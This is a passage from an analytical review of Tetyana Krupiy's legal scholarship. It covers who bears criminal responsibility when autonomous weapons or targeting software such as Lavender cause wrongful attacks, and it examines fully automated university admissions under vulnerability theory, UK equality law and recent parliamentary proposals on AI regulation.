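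Spadaro would instead make sure a human has enough control over the weapon to be directly responsible for the wrong it does. The operator's superiors could then answer for failing to prevent or punish her crimes. This preserves the link between guilt and fault, but it depends on armies keeping that much control, and in the bus case the army has already given it up.

There may be a middle course. Bo expects prosecutions to shift from people who actively commit war crimes to people who fail to supervise, and from direct intent to knowledge and risk. The main question would then be whether the accused could foresee and understand the danger of using the weapon. Spadaro adds that commanders must understand the technology well enough to judge whether their forces can use it lawfully, and that operators need training in how it may malfunction.

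In the bus case, these ideas would focus on why no one put the two figures together. The case against a designer who hid the error rate from the army would be much stronger than the case against one who reported it. Likewise, the case would be much stronger against a commander who ignored the report than against one who never received it. Krupiy's criteria would still help decide who had a duty to pass on the information or ask for it. This version of her proposal seems the easiest to defend, although it would lead to fewer convictions than the list of six suggests, and the ICC's default standard would still exclude people who were merely careless.

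### When everyone is partly responsible

Dividing responsibility among six people may also leave each of them with an excuse. The operator can blame the screen, the designer can blame the cancelled tests, and the executive can point out that the army chose the road. Bo warns that responsibility may become so diffuse that it effectively disappears, but she is equally worried that courts will blame the nearest human. In some aviation accidents, responsibility stayed with the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying.

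She would look at the errors of the whole system, including people and machines. She cites the "forced error", a human mistake that earlier features of the system made inevitable. The operator's failure to abort may well be one. Krupiy's criteria support this inquiry because they direct attention to whoever arranged for one person to watch twelve weapons. They also make it harder for senior people to treat the operator as the only suspect. Nobody has yet tested either approach in court, since, as Bo noted in 2025, there had been no prosecutions for war crimes involving autonomous weapons or other AI targeting systems.

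Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, also want responsibility to extend to commanders, operators, procurement officers and developers. They write mainly about software that recommends targets, such as Lavender, which Israel has used in Gaza. Lavender reportedly flagged as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as potential militants, with an error rate of up to 10%, so the list could have contained some 3,700 mistakes. Analysts reportedly often spent only about 20 seconds on each man. Someone who knew the error rate and the scale could hardly claim that wrongful attacks were unforeseeable, so divided knowledge may be a less serious problem here than in the bus case.

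Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability, which would allow convictions without proof of fault. They propose that courts adapt existing doctrines by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates" and "digital co-perpetrators". If software were a digital subordinate, commanders would have to train and monitor it much as they do soldiers, while any discipline would fall on the humans involved. Spadaro's objection applies here, because command responsibility requires an underlying crime, and calling software a subordinate doesn't make its actions criminal.

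Their second idea relies on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel leader. The court found him guilty as an accessory to crimes in an attack on the village of Bogoro, for which he had supplied weapons. Scharf and Bazzy would similarly convict people who knowingly contribute to a high-risk AI system, even if they do not intend the particular harm.

The analogy is weak for the bus. Katanga helped a group whose criminal purpose he knew. The six people behind the LAWS wanted to destroy troop carriers, which is lawful, and the machine had no purpose that they could have shared. Accessory liability would work better if some of them had agreed to let the weapon attack vehicles and had not cared who was inside. Scharf and Bazzy also suggest at one point that it could cover people who merely "should have known" that they were enabling a system that bypassed legal safeguards.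 That negligence standard requires less than the awareness on which Katanga's conviction rested.

None of these writers cites Krupiy, even though Scharf and Bazzy published in the same journal as her 2018 article. They therefore seem to have concluded independently of her work that responsibility must extend beyond the operator and commander. The lack of citations also suggests that her test has not become a common reference point in the debate.

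### Designers who worked before the war

The designer is probably the hardest of the six to convict. A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, but the designer may have finished the software in peacetime, for a customer with no particular enemy in mind. Spadaro lists three obstacles besides the mental element: showing that international humanitarian law applied at the time, that the conduct was connected to the conflict, and that the conduct caused the crime.

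Causation is difficult to establish because so many people act between the design and the attack. The executive cancels tests, the army buys the weapon, and a commander chooses where to send it. Bo expects courts to ask what the developer could have foreseen, but warns that some opaque AI methods may make causation impossible to establish. If the weapon learns in the field, the designer can also argue that its software had changed between delivery and the attack on the bus. Krupiy expects manufacturers to install recording devices so that investigators can trace how a weapon reached its assessment. The recordings might show that the weapon relied on the bus's shape or colour, but not whether the designer should have anticipated this years earlier.

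Krupiy says a person must have exercised authority "in the circumstances", but her wording leaves unclear whether this means the circumstances of the attack or the whole history that led to it. The first reading would exclude most designers, although she names them among the six.

The designer is easier to prosecute if he keeps working on the weapon during the war. Suppose the army tells him that the LAWS has already attacked one bus, and he sends back an update without correcting the fault. He now knows about the conflict and the danger, and his work is directly connected to the fighting. A prosecutor would still have to prove the required state of mind, but would no longer have to rely on a decision made years before the war began.

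## Automated decisions, vulnerability and equality law

In *A vulnerability analysis*, Krupiy (2020) examines the use of AI to predict how people will perform and to decide what they are entitled to, which she calls an AI decision-making process. Her case is a university that lets software choose its students. The university first has to decide what counts as a good student. She prefers "process" to the more common "system" because the decision begins when a computer scientist formulates the problem, before anything is built. Her definition covers only fully automated decisions and excludes cases where a person uses the software's analysis to decide.

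### Vulnerability theory

Martha Fineman's theory treats vulnerability as part of being human rather than the mark of a weak group, because everyone has a body and anyone can fall ill, grow old or lose a livelihood. People differ in resilience, the ability to recover from setbacks and take opportunities, and they get much of it from institutions. Fineman lists five kinds of resources that institutions provide: material goods, social networks, human assets such as education and employment, religion and culture, and the natural environment. Because the state shapes these institutions through law, she wants it to reform those that distribute resources unequally.

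Formal equality means applying the same rule to everyone. Fineman criticises it, partly by citing a 2007 case in which the US Supreme Court stopped Seattle from using race to balance its school intakes. Krupiy's example is New York, where children list twelve high schools and an algorithm fills each school with the highest-graded applicants. Five schools rejected a thirteen-year-old she calls Jimmy because his grade was 85 and their cut-off was 90.

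Krupiy would first ask whether the children who got in ahead of Jimmy had attended better-funded schools or had private tutors. If only merit mattered, Jimmy would have no complaint, whatever advantages the other children had. In the United States, one school can receive three times as much funding as another in the same city. In the United Kingdom, children from the richest fifth of families are four times as likely to have a tutor.

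However, a clerk with a list of grades could have produced the same result in New York. The injustice there comes from unequal schools and a cut-off that doesn't account for them, so we can learn little about AI from the example. The argument therefore depends on the university case to show what prediction adds.

### An applicant whose marks reflect a barrier

In the university case, the software might predict an applicant's future examination results from past grades, extracurricular activities, personal statements and samples of work. It finds patterns in the records of earlier students and compares the applicant with those who resemble her. A decision rule, such as admitting the applicants with the highest predicted results, then determines whether she receives an offer.

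The developers' choices affect who gets in. If they define success as high marks in exams that reward memorisation, the software will favour applicants with good memories. They also have to represent qualities such as creativity with numbers, which can be poor substitutes. Krupiy cites a study in which scores on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate programmes, did not accurately predict how Yale lecturers rated psychology students' analytical, creative and practical skills.

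Joanne, an invented applicant, is partially sighted. In her second-to-last year at school she had no software to read textbooks aloud, and her marks averaged 58. The school then bought the software, and in her final year she averaged 76. The university's process uses the average for both years, which is 67, and rejects everyone below 70. A reader who knew when the software arrived would probably consider 76 the better guide to how she would do at university.

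Adding information about sight loss to the model might make things worse. If earlier partially sighted students did badly because lecturers used slides they couldn't read, the model would associate sight loss with low marks and reduce Joanne's predicted result. The prediction might even be accurate, partly because of the university's own failings. To help her, the university would have to change what it selects for, perhaps by giving credit for barriers that applicants have overcome.

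Krupiy doubts that a formula can do this properly. She imagines a white girl who is bullied for being bisexual and also cares for a relative, and a boy of colour with a chronic illness, and asks how anyone could compare their disadvantages precisely. She draws on the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's concept of intersectionality, the idea that several disadvantages together can do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. This is a good argument against adding a fixed number of points for each barrier, but an admissions officer choosing between these two teenagers has no precise scale either.

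### Categories and human diversity

Krupiy combines vulnerability theory with three other bodies of thought, mainly to question the categories that such models use. She takes from feminist writers such as Donna Haraway the idea that every observer has a limited point of view, so a model of an applicant reflects the choices of the people who built it. Queer legal theory rejects sorting people by sexual orientation because the categories help keep one group subordinate to another. Krupiy therefore objects even to IBM's proposal to correct bias by giving extra points to members of disadvantaged groups. She adds that many people have good reasons not to disclose that they belong to such a group.

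Critical disability theory treats disability as partly a product of how society is organised. Krupiy applies this to intelligence, arguing that tests measure skills that a knowledge-based economy happens to value, while a farmer who keeps a crop alive in bad conditions also solves difficult problems. One criterion for intellectual disability is an IQ score two standard deviations below the mean. If scores follow a bell curve and testers keep resetting the mean, about 2.3% of people will fall below that line however able the population becomes. This supports her view that the line is a convention, though it doesn't show that the differences in ability are also conventions.

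Krupiy also sees a similarity with eugenics, whose supporters measured people, looked for correlations between their traits and declared some groups superior. She acknowledges that data scientists have no such aim, but expects that models linking group characteristics to top performance will stigmatise the groups that score badly. The comparison seems overstated for a university that only scores individuals and keeps the model private. Eugenicists also claimed that poverty was inherited, which an admissions model does not imply.

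Her argument about essays holds up less well today. Her example is Queen's song "I Want to Break Free", which she reads as Freddie Mercury's account of beginning a homosexual relationship in a hostile society. She argues that software that represents words by their distance from one another would miss both his anguish and the history behind it. Language models can now explain such an allusion. The band's bassist, John Deacon, wrote the song, so the example also shows that a sympathetic human reader can find a singer's life story in words somebody else wrote. Krupiy did accept that her concerns would diminish as machines came closer to human understanding.

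### Why Krupiy calls the process an institution

Krupiy argues that an AI decision-making process is more than a tool that serves a purpose its user has already chosen, because it changes how people relate to one another and to organisations. It determines which of an applicant's qualities count and how she can show them, and it groups applicants together. If a model considers only grades, for example, it will put many young mothers who lack support in the same group and mark them as poor candidates. They then have less chance of getting a degree and a good job, which makes their position even more unequal.

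Applicants may also adapt by writing the essays they think the software rewards, and parents may steer their children towards friends whose habits it associates with success. The effects could accumulate if universities, employers and banks all use such processes. After the university rejects Joanne, an employer's software may give her a low score because she has no degree.

Krupiy also expects political consequences. People who cannot see how the developers' choices affected a rejection may blame themselves for it. They will also find it harder to explain to the government why it was unjust, so the government will be under less pressure to act.

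Krupiy supports these predictions mainly with theory and with research on other uses of software, such as Virginia Eubanks's interviews with people who applied for state benefits in Indiana. Krupiy doesn't present data from a university that selects students entirely by AI. Ordinary exams also sort people and influence how parents raise their children, so the idea of an institution fits human selection as well. Automation mostly adds uniformity, since a single design choice affects every applicant and several universities may buy the same product. The effect need not be bad, and Krupiy says that giving more weight to students' socioeconomic status would strengthen solidarity between them.

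### Twelve minutes per application

Krupiy acknowledges at the start of her article that human selectors are also hurried and biased. Erica Curtis, a former admissions evaluator at Brown University, spent twelve minutes on each application, which included test scores, a transcript, a personal statement and several essays. An evaluator working that fast may overlook an applicant's abilities or the barriers behind a weak record. In Joanne's case, they could miss the date her reading software arrived if it appeared only once, in a teacher's letter.

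Krupiy replies that universities can take steps to reduce their officers' bias. She also points out that a person who reads an application can notice and report that the procedure is putting someone at a disadvantage, whereas nobody reads the applications in a fully automated process. She thinks adding a human supervisor may not be practical, because a supervisor who considered every application carefully would make the software redundant.

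This reply compares improved human selection with unimproved software. A university can test software by changing one detail in thousands of applications and seeing whether the decisions change, which is much harder to do with an admissions officer. But the test finds only the problems someone thought to look for, and the university may not think to check when a school bought its reading software.

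The lack of time is easier to fix. Spending 24 minutes instead of 12 on each of 10,000 applications would take another 2,000 hours, a little more than one full-time job for a year. Krupiy's case for human selection is persuasive if the university will pay for this extra time. Otherwise, Joanne may do no better with a person than with an automated system.

Krupiy also mentions a pilot project by UCAS, the British university admissions service. UCAS reported that an algorithm had selected the same applicants as admissions officers, but did not reveal how the algorithm worked. If the report is accurate, the algorithm did no worse than the officers, but it also reproduced any bias in their choices.

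Krupiy concludes that legislation should require human decision-makers where organisations evaluate people's capabilities, such as in education, employment and banking. In her conference abstract *Social injustices in the era of the fourth industrial revolution*, she extends her criticism to predictions that only help a person decide. She distinguishes these from the use of AI to detect past unequal treatment.

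### Direct and indirect discrimination

Equality law may give a rejected applicant a remedy even when the law allows automated decisions. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as disability, race or sex. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts people who share one of these characteristics at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

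If the software reduced Joanne's score because her file mentioned sight loss, she could claim direct discrimination. The minimum average of 70 applies to everyone, so it would raise a question of indirect discrimination. The university would say it needs students who can pass their exams, and she could answer that using her latest marks would have served that aim better. She could also rely on the university's duty to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people.

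Evidence may be a bigger obstacle than the legal definitions. Suppose the university admits 30% of sighted applicants but only 12% of partially sighted ones (three of 25). Joanne would need figures like these to show a pattern, but all she has is a rejection letter. The university may not have them either if applicants prefer not to disclose a disability. This is a problem for Krupiy's criticism of categories, because lawyers often need data about groups to show that a neutral rule harms one of them. Krupiy favours the legal scholar Sandra Wachter's proposal to prohibit differential treatment based on a person's association with a protected group, so that people would not have to disclose their own characteristics.

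Krupiy developed the argument about disability with Martin Scheinin, a law professor at the European University Institute. In *Disability Discrimination in the Digital Realm* (2023), they argue that using AI can itself "construct a disability". The idea fits the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which describes disability as resulting from the interaction between people's impairments and the barriers around them. If a university scored video interviews partly on eye contact, the software would create a new barrier for Joanne, even though she might be perfectly able to study for the degree.

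Krupiy and Scheinin propose a test for digital discrimination based on disability and argue that lawyers can read it into the existing convention, so states would not need to negotiate an amendment. They then develop a general test for international human rights law that would not be limited to listed protected characteristics. This could matter because software may disadvantage people for something no legislator has thought of, such as submitting forms late at night. But every selection process disadvantages somebody, so a general test must separate wrongful exclusion from ordinary rejection. The convention would also help Joanne only indirectly in Britain, because Parliament has not made it part of domestic law.

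### Gaps in British and European law

Krupiy has called for changes to the Equality Act in two pieces from 2024 listed by Newcastle University. The title of one includes the claim that "artificial intelligence widens existing gaps in protection from discrimination". Her 2020 article suggests where some of these gaps might be. Neither poverty nor caring for a relative is a protected characteristic. Joanne's position would be weaker if her marks had suffered because she was looking after her sick father rather than because of her sight loss.

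The Act also deals poorly with combined disadvantages. Section 14 covers direct discrimination because of two characteristics together, but successive governments did not bring it into force for well over a decade. Another gap narrowed in 2024, and people who lack a protected characteristic can now sometimes claim indirect discrimination if a rule harms them in the same way as those who have it. For example, a man whose marks fell while he cared for a relative might have a claim if the rule disadvantages women because more of them are carers.

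Others think existing law applies well enough. In oral evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness said that legal responsibilities are the same whether an organisation uses AI, linear regression or another statistical method. That seems correct for the definition of discrimination, and a court could treat Joanne's cut-off like any other admissions rule. But this doesn't help her find out how the software reached its decision. Regulators may struggle to find out for her, since at least 13 have responsibilities relating to AI, and Computer Weekly reported in February 2026 that they need more funding and closer cooperation.

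Krupiy also argued in 2024 that the EU should update its AI Act to comply with human rights. The Act, as adopted that year, classifies software that determines admission to education as high-risk. Universities may use such software subject to requirements such as risk management and human oversight. Her 2020 proposal would go further by requiring a person to make the decision.

### The 2025 submissions and the parliamentary inquiry

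In 2025, Krupiy responded to the British government's call for evidence on equality law, which covered combined discrimination among other subjects. She also sent *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry* (2025) to a parliamentary committee examining AI regulation. Newcastle has embargoed the text of that submission until publication.

Krupiy makes a more sweeping recommendation in her evidence to Parliament, *Written evidence submitted by Dr Tetyana Krupiy*, than in her 2020 article. She argues that AI cannot reliably predict people's behaviour and that people cannot adequately oversee it, and she calls for a law against using it to make predictions about people. Taken literally, this would seem to prohibit forecasting which pupils will need extra help with reading. Such a forecast could direct resources to the people vulnerability theory is meant to help, so a ban on using predictions to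 deny people opportunities would fit her theory better.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its findings in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026, after receiving more than 70 written submissions. In 2020, Krupiy had cited a warning by Karen Yeung, the committee's special adviser, that AI could dehumanise social life. The committee criticises the freedom of large technology companies to pass liability to the organisations that use their products. In Joanne's case, the company that chose what the software predicts might escape responsibility while the university faced her claim. Krupiy's work on distributed accountability for autonomous weapons addresses a similar problem.

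In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a single regulator. Developers as well as users would have to take steps to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights. Some high-risk systems would need advance approval, while low-risk systems would face lighter rules. The law would also ban certain uses, possibly including inappropriate profiling. This is more selective than a ban on predictions about people.

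The committee is closer to Krupiy on human oversight. It wants stronger data protection rules on automated decisions and says that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself make human involvement meaningful. Parliament had moved in the other direction a year earlier with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows organisations to make significant decisions by automated means alone in more circumstances, provided they offer safeguards such as human intervention.

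Rijo (2026) reported in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* that the government had two months to answer the committee's 20 recommendations. Privacy International states in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed without any commitments. For now, Joanne could ask the university for a human review under data protection law or bring a claim under the Equality Act, but British law does not require a person to make the original decision.
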